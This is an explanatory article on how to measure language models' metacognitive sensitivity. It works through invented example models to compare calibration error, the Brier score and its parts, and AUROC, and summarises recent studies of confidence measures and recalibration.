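# Which metric should measure a language model's metacognitive sensitivity

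## What metacognitive sensitivity is and what can be mistaken for it

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. It became a prominent subject in psychology in the 1970s and 1980s, and since about 2023 researchers have also applied the term to large language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find in *Metacognition in LLMs* that these researchers use it loosely, for anything from confidence scores to a model's revision of its own draft. Metacognitive sensitivity is a measurable part of metacognition. It is how well a model's confidence in its answers separates the correct ones from the incorrect ones. To measure it, a researcher obtains a number for the model's confidence in each answer.

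Researchers score metacognitive sensitivity with expected calibration error, the Brier score, AUROC, selective risk curves, meta-d' and measures from information theory. These metrics do not all measure the same property, and they can rank the same models differently. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two models. One reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. The other gets 80% right, and reports 95% confidence whenever it is right and 60% whenever it is wrong. The first model has the better expected calibration error, but only the second model's confidence reports let a user pick out the wrong answers.

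### Sensitivity, bias, calibration and efficiency

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of judgment. A type 1 judgment is about the question itself, such as whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. A type 2 judgment is about whether one's own answer is right. Metacognitive sensitivity is a property of type 2 judgments, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish it from metacognitive bias and metacognitive efficiency. Bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence overall, whether or not the answers are right. Efficiency is sensitivity relative to what performance on the task would allow.

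Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a model's confidence values separate its correct answers from its errors. Bias is how high or low those values are overall. Raising all of them by the same amount changes the bias but not the sensitivity.

Efficiency is distinguished from sensitivity because task performance limits sensitivity. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who guesses blindly between two options. Half the guesses are right by chance, and the guesser has no information that distinguishes them from the errors. The guesser's confidence therefore cannot separate correct guesses from errors, however good their insight into their own mind.

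Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A model is well calibrated at 80% confidence if 80% of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. Calibration is close to bias, but a model can have no bias on average and still be poorly calibrated. If a model reports 90% confidence on half its answers and gets 70% of them right, and reports 70% on the other half and gets 90% right, its average confidence matches its accuracy. It is still overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

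Good sensitivity can go with bad calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a participant who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. These ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, but 99% is far too high for answers that are always wrong.

Terms for sensitivity are used inconsistently, so it is safer to check what a paper computed than to go by the word in its title. Fleming and Lau list "metacognitive accuracy", "discrimination" and "reliability" among the names for sensitivity, while forecasters commonly use "reliability" for calibration. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, use "calibration" for whether confidence ranks outcomes correctly, which is sensitivity. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical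 Reasoning* (2026) is unusually explicit about its measures. It compares average confidence with accuracy to measure bias, uses AUROC as its main measure of sensitivity, and uses the ratio of meta-d' to d' as an exploratory measure of efficiency.

### One confidence value and one label per answer

All these metrics are calculated from a confidence value for each answer and a label that marks the answer correct or wrong. Fleming and Lau state formally that every measure of metacognitive sensitivity reduces to operations on the joint distribution of confidence and accuracy. The calculation leaves out the question's wording, its difficulty and how the model reached its answer, unless a researcher splits the data by one of these factors.

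A single overall self-rating is not enough to measure metacognitive sensitivity. If a model rates its knowledge of history at nine out of ten and then does badly on a history test, it may tend to give high ratings in general, or it may be unable to tell when it is wrong. Distinguishing between these explanations requires many answers, each with a confidence rating and a record of whether it was correct.

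Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from several sources, which they can't do with a person in an experiment. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods for measuring confidence and sorts them into three families.

*Verbalized confidence* is a number, such as "73%", that the model writes in its reply when asked how confident it is. It requires no access to the model's internals, which makes it convenient for commercial systems.

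*Token-probability confidence* is based on the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens, the small pieces of text it writes in. In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can read off the probability of the chosen option. For free answers, Cacioli averages the logarithms of the answer tokens' probabilities. This average can rank answers from more to less confident, but it is zero or negative, so its calibration can't be assessed until someone converts it into a probability. Cacioli also cautions that it partly measures fluency.

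*Sampling-based confidence* comes from asking the same question repeatedly. If eight of ten replies agree, the confidence is 80%.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all three kinds with another variant, the hedges in a model's prose, and maps each hedging phrase to a distribution of confidence values.

The choice of how to extract a model's confidence matters because verbalized and token-probability confidence do not measure the same thing, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Earlier comparisons of the two disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which does better can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. A sensitivity score therefore describes a model together with the method used to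 extract its confidence.

### Models A, B and C

Three invented models make the differences easier to follow. Each answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

| Model | Confidence reported | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| A | 60% | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| C | 99% | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| C | 95% | 35 | 20 | 15 |

Model A is right on about 92% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and on about 57% of those it gives with 60% confidence. Its confidence is only slightly higher than its accuracy.

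Model B gives every answer 80% confidence. It is right 80% of the time, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help find the 20 errors. Confidence that hardly varies is common in practice. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) that were further trained to follow instructions put near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of their answers when just asked for a percentage, whether the answers are right or wrong. Like Model B's, their confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and it is also poorly calibrated.

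Model C gives the same answers as Model A, but its confidence is 99% where A's is 95%, and 95% where A's is 60%. It is badly overconfident, especially on the lower group, where it is right little more than half the time. But its two confidence levels sort the answers into the same two groups as Model A's, even though they are 4 points apart instead of 35. Models A and C therefore have equal metacognitive sensitivity, while Model B has none.

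### What a sensitivity metric should not respond to

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, uses the term "nuisance variable" for any property of behaviour not directly related to metacognitive ability. For language models, the most important such influences are overall confidence, accuracy, and the mix of easy and hard questions.

Model A and Model C differ in overall confidence. The argument for excluding this difference from a measure of sensitivity is that people can choose to use the high or low end of a scale without knowing any more or less about their errors, and a prompt that asks for caution might shift a model's numbers in the same way. But extreme bias can remove the evidence of sensitivity as well as hide it. If Model C had written 99% on everything, the data would not have distinguished its two groups, and no metric could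 have recovered the difference.

Accuracy affects metacognitive sensitivity because, as the blind guesser illustrates, a model's information limits how well it can judge its answers. A model that is better at the task usually has more information to judge them with. Servajean and Servajean therefore point out that a difference in sensitivity between two models may only reflect a difference in how well they do the task. In one of their experiments, models had to detect whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. GPT-5's type 1 sensitivity was more than double that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and of Mistral-Medium-2508. One would expect GPT-5's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones better on that task even if it made no better use of its information. Models A, B and C all get 80 answers right, so accuracy cannot explain why A and B differ.

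Matching accuracy, however, does not control for the mix of easy and hard questions. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, give an extreme example. Half the trials in a two-choice test are impossible, so people guess and get 50% right, and half are trivial, so they get 100% right. Their overall accuracy is 75%, the same as on a test made up entirely of medium trials. On the mixed test, anyone can give low confidence to the impossible trials and high confidence to the trivial ones, whereas on the uniform test the trials all look alike and the person has to notice which individual judgments went wrong. The same person's confidence is therefore far more informative on the mixed test, even though accuracy is the same.

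Rahnev and Fleming then checked this in data from 31 people who had judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. The original experiment had continually adjusted the contrast to hold performance near 71%. They computed five measures of metacognition for each person, first from the trials at that person's most frequent contrast and then from all trials. Task performance did not differ significantly between the two sets, but all five measures were higher across all trials. One of them, the M-ratio, divides meta-d' by d' to correct for performance, yet it rose by 0.18 on a scale where 1 is the theoretical ideal. Correcting for accuracy therefore does not correct for question mix. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, describe the mechanism, which is that variation in difficulty is itself a cue to confidence.

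All of Model A's apparent sensitivity could come from that cue. Suppose that the 65 questions on which it reported 95% were easy and the other 35 were hard. Then it gave right and wrong answers the same confidence within each group, so it never distinguished a correct answer from an error on an equally difficult question. The table above would be the same, so no metric computed from it alone can distinguish this Model A from one that detects its own errors.

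Psychologists can hold difficulty roughly constant in the laboratory, and Fleming and Lau assume that they do, so that changes in confidence and accuracy reflect noise inside the observer. Tests of language models usually mix questions of every difficulty. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve particular problems. On factual recall, they found that the models largely shared one scale of difficulty and differed mainly in the point on that scale where they stopped answering "yes". The mix of subjects also affects the score. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models on 1,500 exam-style questions, reports that one model had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on natural science, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

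To test whether a model has knowledge of its own errors, researchers must remove the effect of question mix on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But if the model will be used on that same mix of questions, the separation is useful whatever its source.

### Which property an application needs

Abstaining means withholding the answers a model is least confident in. With Model A or Model C, an operator who withholds the lower-confidence group loses 20 right answers and removes 15 of the 20 errors. Model B's confidence gives the operator no basis for choosing which answers to withhold. The same is true of routing, if that means passing a model's doubtful questions to a person or a stronger system. Both uses need confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, and Model C's inflated numbers do no harm as long as the operator sets the cut-off from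 past results.

Cacioli tested the link on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, keeping the half of each model's answers with the highest token-probability confidence. Gemma-2-Instruct, the most accurate, rose from 62.7% correct to 80.1%. Llama-3-Base, the least accurate, rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. Across the four models, the gain was larger when confidence was more informative, and it did not track the model's accuracy. However, the ranking covers only four models, and a less accurate model also has more errors to remove. Gemma-2-Instruct was still more accurate than Llama-3-Base after the selection, so an operator choosing between them would have to consider accuracy as well.

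Calibration is necessary when someone reads a model's confidence as a probability. A user who sees 95% on 35 of Model C's answers will expect about 33 of them to be right, but only 20 are. A rule fixed in advance, such as "answer only above 90%", fails for the same reason. It withholds Model A's doubtful answers but lets all of Model C's through. A router that picks whichever model reports the higher confidence has the same problem. It would choose Model C over Model A on every question, and also over a more accurate model that reported lower confidence.

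## Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence values are from the probabilities that its answers are right. It dates from 2015 and became common in machine learning after Guo and colleagues used it in 2017 to show that deep neural networks were often badly calibrated. Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950. ECE doesn't measure metacognitive sensitivity, and the Brier score combines it with two other quantities.

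### Computing ECE for the three models

To compute ECE, a researcher sorts the answers into bins, which are groups with similar confidence. In each bin the researcher takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

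Model A's answers fall into two bins. It assigned 95% confidence to 65 answers and got 92.3% of them right, a gap of 0.027. It assigned 60% confidence to the other 35 and got 57.1% of them right, a gap of 0.029. Its ECE is 0.65 × 0.027 + 0.35 × 0.029 = 0.028.

Model B has one bin, with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Model C has the same two groups of answers as Model A, but its gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.067 and 0.379, so its ECE is 0.65 × 0.067 + 0.35 × 0.379 = 0.176.

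Model B has the best ECE of the three, although it is the only one whose confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE toward zero this way, by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Models A and C separate right from wrong answers equally well, yet C's ECE is more than six times A's.

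When confidence hardly varies, ECE mostly follows accuracy. If Model B still reported 80% on a harder test but got only half the answers right, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.30. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) documents such a case in models that answer questions about images and whose verbalized confidence was nearly constant. The ECE of that confidence was between about 0.02 and 0.12 in most conditions, but 0.65 in one low-light condition. On clean images, where one of the models was 99% accurate, plots of accuracy against confidence looked alike for its verbalized confidence and for a confidence measure taken from inside the model. But the internal measure had an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting errors, while the verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance.

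### How bins change the result

ECE depends on how many bins a researcher uses and where their boundaries lie. The previous section described a model that is overconfident by 20 points on half its answers and underconfident by 20 points on the other half. Its ECE is 0.20 if the two halves fall in separate bins, but 0 if they share one bin, because average confidence then equals accuracy. Splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it, because overconfident and underconfident answers that cancelled out in the original bin may no longer do so. Models A and C avoid this problem only because each is overconfident in both of its groups.

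Narrow bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated because each bin holds few answers. A model that is right on 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence in the long run will get exactly eight out of ten right only about 30% of the time. Chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.10 in a bin of ten answers and about 0.03 in a bin of 100. Since ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these errors add up instead of cancelling. Model A's ECE of 0.028 is no larger than one would expect from a perfectly calibrated model on a test of this size.

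The choice of bins matters more for verbalized confidence, because models mostly write a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100, and the three most frequent values covered between 78% and 92% of each model's answers. If a model writes mostly 90, 95 and 100, nearly all its answers fall in the top bin when there are ten bins of equal width. ECE is then little more than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is a measure of metacognitive bias. With 20 bins, a boundary at 95% splits this large group and changes the result.

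For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Dai and Wang obtained an ECE of 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. Switching to 10 bins with equal numbers of answers lowered it from 0.082 to 0.051. The model's answers and confidence values were the same throughout. The effect of changing the type of bin was about as large as the difference in ECE between GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick, which was 0.033 with 10 equal-width bins. Comparing ECE values from two papers is therefore unsafe unless both used the same bins. The choice of bins can matter less within one study, as Dai and Wang's ranking of confidence scales stayed the same for all three bin counts.

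If a model uses only a few values, a researcher can group the answers by exact value instead of using bins, as in the calculations for Models A, B and C. This removes the arbitrary boundaries, but a value that the model wrote only five times still gives a very noisy estimate.

Bins can also favour one repair method over another. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, point out that researchers evaluate some methods on the same bins the methods use to adjust confidence, which is circular. They also show that ECE with fixed bins can give a better score to the worse of two sets of probabilities. Their experiments mostly concern classifiers for tabular data, not language models, but ECE is calculated the same way for both. They recommend choosing between methods by the Brier score or a similar measure that needs no bins.

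### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. For Model A, each of the 60 correct answers at 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025, and each of the five wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025. Each of the 20 correct answers at 60% confidence adds 0.4² = 0.16, and each of the 15 wrong ones adds 0.6² = 0.36. The total is 13.26, and dividing by 100 answers gives 0.133. The same calculation gives 0.160 for Model B and 0.185 for Model C.

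Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting the true probability. Giving every answer the same confidence therefore worsens the expected score if the forecaster could have told which answers were more likely to be correct, which is why Model A beats Model B on the Brier score.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score has three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation.

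In the notation of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a group of answers has confidence *p*, and a share *q* of them are correct. Each correct answer scores (1 − *p*)² and each wrong one scores *p*², so the group's average Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second would remain even if *p* equaled *q*, because the group contains both correct and wrong answers.

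For Model A, the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the two groups is 0.132. For all 100 answers taken together, it would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. Sorting the answers into a more accurate and a less accurate group has reduced it by 0.028, and this reduction is the resolution. So:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared calibration gap, so a lower value is better, despite the name. *Beyond Confidence* describes ECE as the version of reliability that uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones.

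*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports both expected calibration error and the Brier score for language models' ratings of themselves. The Brier score's *resolution* term measures how much accuracy varies between confidence groups. It is the weighted average of (*q* − overall accuracy)², where *q* is the accuracy within a group. The *uncertainty* term is overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so it does not depend on confidence.

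| Model | ECE | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.028 | 0.133 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.160 |
| B | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 0.160 |

The resolution column matches the models' metacognitive sensitivity, with equal values for A and C and zero for B. AUROC shows the same pattern, at 0.75 for A and C and 0.5 for B. But the total Brier score is worse for Model C than for Model B, because C's overconfidence adds 0.053 to its score and its resolution subtracts only 0.028. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that Model B's confidence was more informative.

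The total Brier score also changes with accuracy. A model that gets 95 of 100 answers right and reports 95% confidence on all of them has a Brier score of 0.048, far better than Model A's, although its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its whole advantage comes from the uncertainty term. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) therefore limits comparisons of that term to a single model on a single dataset.

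*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a real counterpart to Model B. The study compared three confidence measures for small Qwen2.5 models on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. The measures were verbalized confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state.

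| Confidence measure | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. Agreement among samples had twice the ECE, but also twice the resolution. After calibration, the verbalized values stayed close to the models' overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set they never exceeded 50%. Here the Brier score ranked the three measures in the same order as resolution because all of them had small calibration errors. With Model C's overconfidence, the two rankings would have differed.

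Resolution has its own limits as a measure of sensitivity. It can't exceed uncertainty, so a model with 95% accuracy can score at most 0.048, even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Resolution also doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with right answers or wrong ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that assigns probability 0 to everything true and 1 to everything false. This classifier has the highest possible resolution because its outputs separate the cases perfectly, even though it ranks them in reverse.

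Two models with nearly equal resolution can also differ in how useful their confidence is. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, gives low confidence to four of its wrong answers, and gives the same high confidence to the other 96 answers. Its resolution is 0.027, almost the same as Model A's. An operator who withholds the low-confidence answers removes four errors and loses no correct answers. With Model A, the operator removes 15 errors but loses 20 correct answers. Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is compared with losing a correct answer.

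The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only if all answers in a bin have the same confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, verbalized values varied within the ten bins, and the sum of the parts differed from the actual Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006. That is larger than the 0.002 reliability of verbalized confidence in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, so small differences between the parts may only reflect how the answers were binned.

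### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each confidence value with a better estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. A researcher estimates the new values from answers already marked right or wrong, then applies them to new answers. For Model C, 99% would become 92.3% and 95% would become 57.1%. On these 100 answers, its ECE would fall to 0 and its Brier score to 0.132.

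Recalibrating Model C's confidence with a strictly increasing function would not change how it ranks its answers. AUROC depends only on whether each correct answer's confidence is above, below or equal to each wrong answer's, and the function preserves all of these comparisons. *proxymate* (2026) uses this argument to prove that such recalibration cannot improve ranking. Overconfidence like Model C's can therefore be corrected with enough marked answers, but no function of Model B's single confidence value can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

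Two common recalibration methods differ in whether they preserve the ranking of answers by confidence. *Sigmoid scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide to the software library scikit-learn, this curve is strictly monotonic and so keeps the ranking. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises. If a model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, but on only 70% of those it gives with 90%, isotonic regression merges the two groups. If they are equally large, both get 72.5%, and answers that previously had different ranks are now tied.

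Such a tie removes a wrong ordering on the data used for fitting. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that AUROC on those data does not fall. AUROC can fall on new answers, because the reversal may have been due to chance, in which case the tie discards a correct ordering. According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression overfits small datasets and is recommended only above roughly 1,000 examples.

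Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, show that recalibration can greatly lower ECE without improving the ranking. They trained a small neural network to turn a single confidence score into a probability. For Ministral-3-8B's verbalized confidence on science questions, ECE fell from 0.581 to 0.003, while AUROC stayed at 0.695. For the probability that Gemma-2-9B gave to its own answer being true, on the same questions, ECE fell from 0.381 to 0.026, but AUROC stayed at 0.48, so the score was well calibrated but still useless for finding errors.

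Their network could also learn decreasing functions, which greatly changed AUROC in a few cases. One score computed from Gemma-2-9B's internal states had an AUROC of 0.175 on questions about obscure facts, so it tended to be higher for wrong answers. Recalibration raised the AUROC to 0.822 by reversing the score, which already distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Nine models that took both tests

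Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) graded nine models separately on ranking and calibration in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. They wanted to use a model's confidence to decide when it should retry a problem. Each model attempted 100 problems in text, code and images, rating its chance of success from 0 to 1 before starting and its confidence in its answer afterwards. Only the second rating is a type 2 judgment, because it assesses an answer the model has already given.

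A rating passed if its AUROC was at least 0.60 and its ECE at most 0.15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to pass everything. Claude Opus 4.6 came close enough to be labeled "adequate", and Gemma 4 was labeled "absent metacognitive signal". The other six were labeled "discriminative but miscalibrated" because their confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones but was far from their actual accuracy.

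Cao and colleagues then recalibrated the ratings by training a classifier for each model on both ratings together and converting its output to a probability. They used isotonic regression for seven models and sigmoid scaling for two. The table gives the results for five of the nine models, and its "raw" columns are for the rating after answering.

| Model | Raw AUROC | Raw ECE | Recalibrated AUROC | Recalibrated ECE |
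|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.112 | 0.757 | 0.087 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.171 | 0.754 | 0.193 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.873 | 0.408 | 0.835 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.737 | 0.528 | 0.834 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.655 | 0.518 | 0.699 | 0.044 |

GPT-OSS had a much higher ECE than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but ranked its answers better. After recalibration, GPT-OSS had both the lower ECE and the better ranking. Gemma 4 had the weakest ranking but the lowest recalibrated ECE in the table. Recalibration could change AUROC because the classifier combined two ratings, whereas a strictly increasing function of one rating would have left it unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash's AUROC rose by almost 0.10 because the rating before the attempt was the more informative of the two.

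With only 100 problems per model, the individual figures are uncertain, and Opus 4.6's ECE even rose slightly after recalibration. Trinity, one of the six "discriminative but miscalibrated" models, solved only 4% of the problems, so its AUROC compares four correct answers with 96 wrong ones. The verdict on Gemma 4 is harsher than its results justify, because its rating after answering passed the AUROC threshold and only the earlier rating was near chance. Sonnet 4.6, the only model to pass everything, was also the most accurate, at 58%. If models tend to report high confidence whatever the problem, the most accurate one will have the lowest ECE simply because it is right more often.

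### The case for calibration as the main criterion

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued in September 2026 that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They consider AUROC "less interpretable and less useful for deployment" because it measures only how well models' confidence ranks their answers, not whether their confidence matches their accuracy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) had already mentioned consistent complaints that AUROC contains no information about calibration.

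The argument is strongest for a person who sees one answer with one confidence value. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) considers someone who must decide from such a signal without knowing how the data arose. This person needs the probability of each outcome given the signal, which a calibrated confidence value supplies. A user cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.75 whether to trust an answer given with 95% confidence. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) adds that people can act on calibrated predictions as if they were the best possible, even when they are not.

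An operator's past results can change which answers a system withholds. Suppose that accepting a correct answer scores 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 9, and withholding scores 0. Accepting then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 90%. A user who takes the stated confidence literally accepts every answer with a stated confidence above 90%. An operator who has marked earlier answers knows how accurate the model is at each confidence value, and accepts answers only at the values where it is right more than 90% of the time.

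| Model | User who trusts the number | Operator with past results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −100 | 15 |

The user of Model C accepts all 100 answers, including 20 wrong ones, and would have done much better with Model B. The operator gets as much from Model C as from Model A, and nothing from Model B. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's claim therefore holds for the user, but the informative ranking matters more to the operator. Even for the user, good calibration only prevents harm. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its user still scores 15 points less than Model A's.

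The operator needs calibrated probabilities in a sense. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that no rule using only a given score does better than recalibrating it and applying the cut-off that the costs imply. But the operator can produce those probabilities from past results, and cannot add separation between right and wrong answers that the confidence values lack. Recalibration relies on the new questions resembling the old ones. If they become harder, the answers Model C gives with 99% confidence may no longer be right 92% of the time, and the operator has to mark new answers and recalibrate. An operator who withholds a fixed share of answers, such as the least confident third, doesn't need probabilities at all.

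Part of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's argument supports measuring sensitivity. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, prefer the one whose confidence flags its errors, and name calibration as the difference. But they acknowledge that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. That model's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, yet the model would get a perfect score if benchmarks added only an ECE column, as their proposal would allow.

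The choice also arises with real confidence measures. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested a small Llama model on school mathematics problems. Confidence computed from token probabilities had an ECE of 0.104 and an AUROC of 0.838. CoCoA, a method that combines token probabilities with agreement among sampled answers, had a better ECE of 0.081 but a worse AUROC of 0.786. They recommend token probabilities for ranking and CoCoA for applications that need calibrated confidence. But they put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 only by stretching the range of raw values, so the difference in ECE partly reflects that conversion. An operator with enough answers marked right or wrong could recalibrate the token probabilities and keep their better ranking.

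## AUROC and the ranking of right above wrong answers

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. Ranking metrics dominate research on language models' confidence. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. Of the 146 that tested a method against the correctness of answers, 81 reported only ranking metrics.

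### The type 2 ROC curve

To draw the curve, a researcher chooses a confidence threshold and treats every answer at or above it as high-confidence. The type 2 hit rate is the share of correct answers that are high-confidence, and the type 2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that are. The researcher then lowers the threshold through all the confidence values in the data, as Rahnev and Fleming did with the six-point scale in their contrast experiment. Model A uses only two confidence values, so its curve has one point between the two corners.

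| Threshold for Model A | Correct answers at or above it | Wrong answers at or above it | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting hit rate against false alarm rate and joining the points with straight lines gives a curve with an area of 0.75 under it. Model C's thresholds are 99% and 95%, but the counts are the same, so it has the same curve. Model B's curve is a straight line from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, with an area of 0.5 under it.

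The area is also a probability over pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Model A's 80 correct and 20 wrong answers form 1,600 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 60 × 15 = 900 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 20 × 5 = 100, and the other 600 are ties.

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (correct answers × wrong answers)

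Model A's AUROC is (900 + 300) ÷ 1,600 = 0.75. Model B's is 0.5 because all its pairs are ties. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get more confidence than right ones. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) asked models to remember whether a word had come from the user or from themselves. Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC of 0.34 in the shorter version of the test when it got feedback on its answers.

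Some formulas give ties no points instead of half a point. In *powerROC*, a guide to sample sizes for testing medical prediction models, Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025) count only the pairs in which the positive case has the strictly higher prediction. The difference is negligible when predictions almost never tie. But their formula would give Model A 0.56 and Model B 0, as if Model B's confidence were perfectly reversed instead of uninformative. Half a point is the average score for a tie broken at random, and it matches the straight lines in the curve.

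### When a change of bias changes AUROC

A change of bias, like a strictly increasing recalibration, leaves AUROC the same if it preserves the order of every pair of answers and keeps every tie. *Measuring metacognitive performance* calls this insensitivity to bias a key advantage of AUROC over a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy.

A real change of bias need not be strictly increasing, because confidence can't go above 100%. If a new prompt raised Model A's confidence by 40 points, both of its confidence values would stop at 100%, all the pairs would become ties, and AUROC would fall to 0.5. A smaller shift can also lower AUROC. Suppose the prompt moves 14 of Model A's 35 doubtful answers, eight right and six wrong, up to 95%. The hit rate at 95% rises to 0.85 and the false alarm rate to 0.55, so AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

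Verbalized confidence often piles up at the top in this way. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROC values from 0.527 to 0.683 for models that gave their top confidence to between 87% and 97% of answers. All of the ranking came from the few answers given lower confidence. This also limits how high AUROC can go. If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and gives 90 of the 100 its maximum confidence, AUROC can't exceed 0.625, even if the other ten answers are all wrong.

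This kind of limit makes one published AUROC hard to explain. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions. It was right on 79% of those and 78% of all questions, so a confidence of 100 was barely evidence of a correct answer. If these figures described a single set of answers, AUROC could not be higher than about 0.6, yet Dai and Wang give 0.79. Their figures are averages over three tests, which may account for some of the gap.

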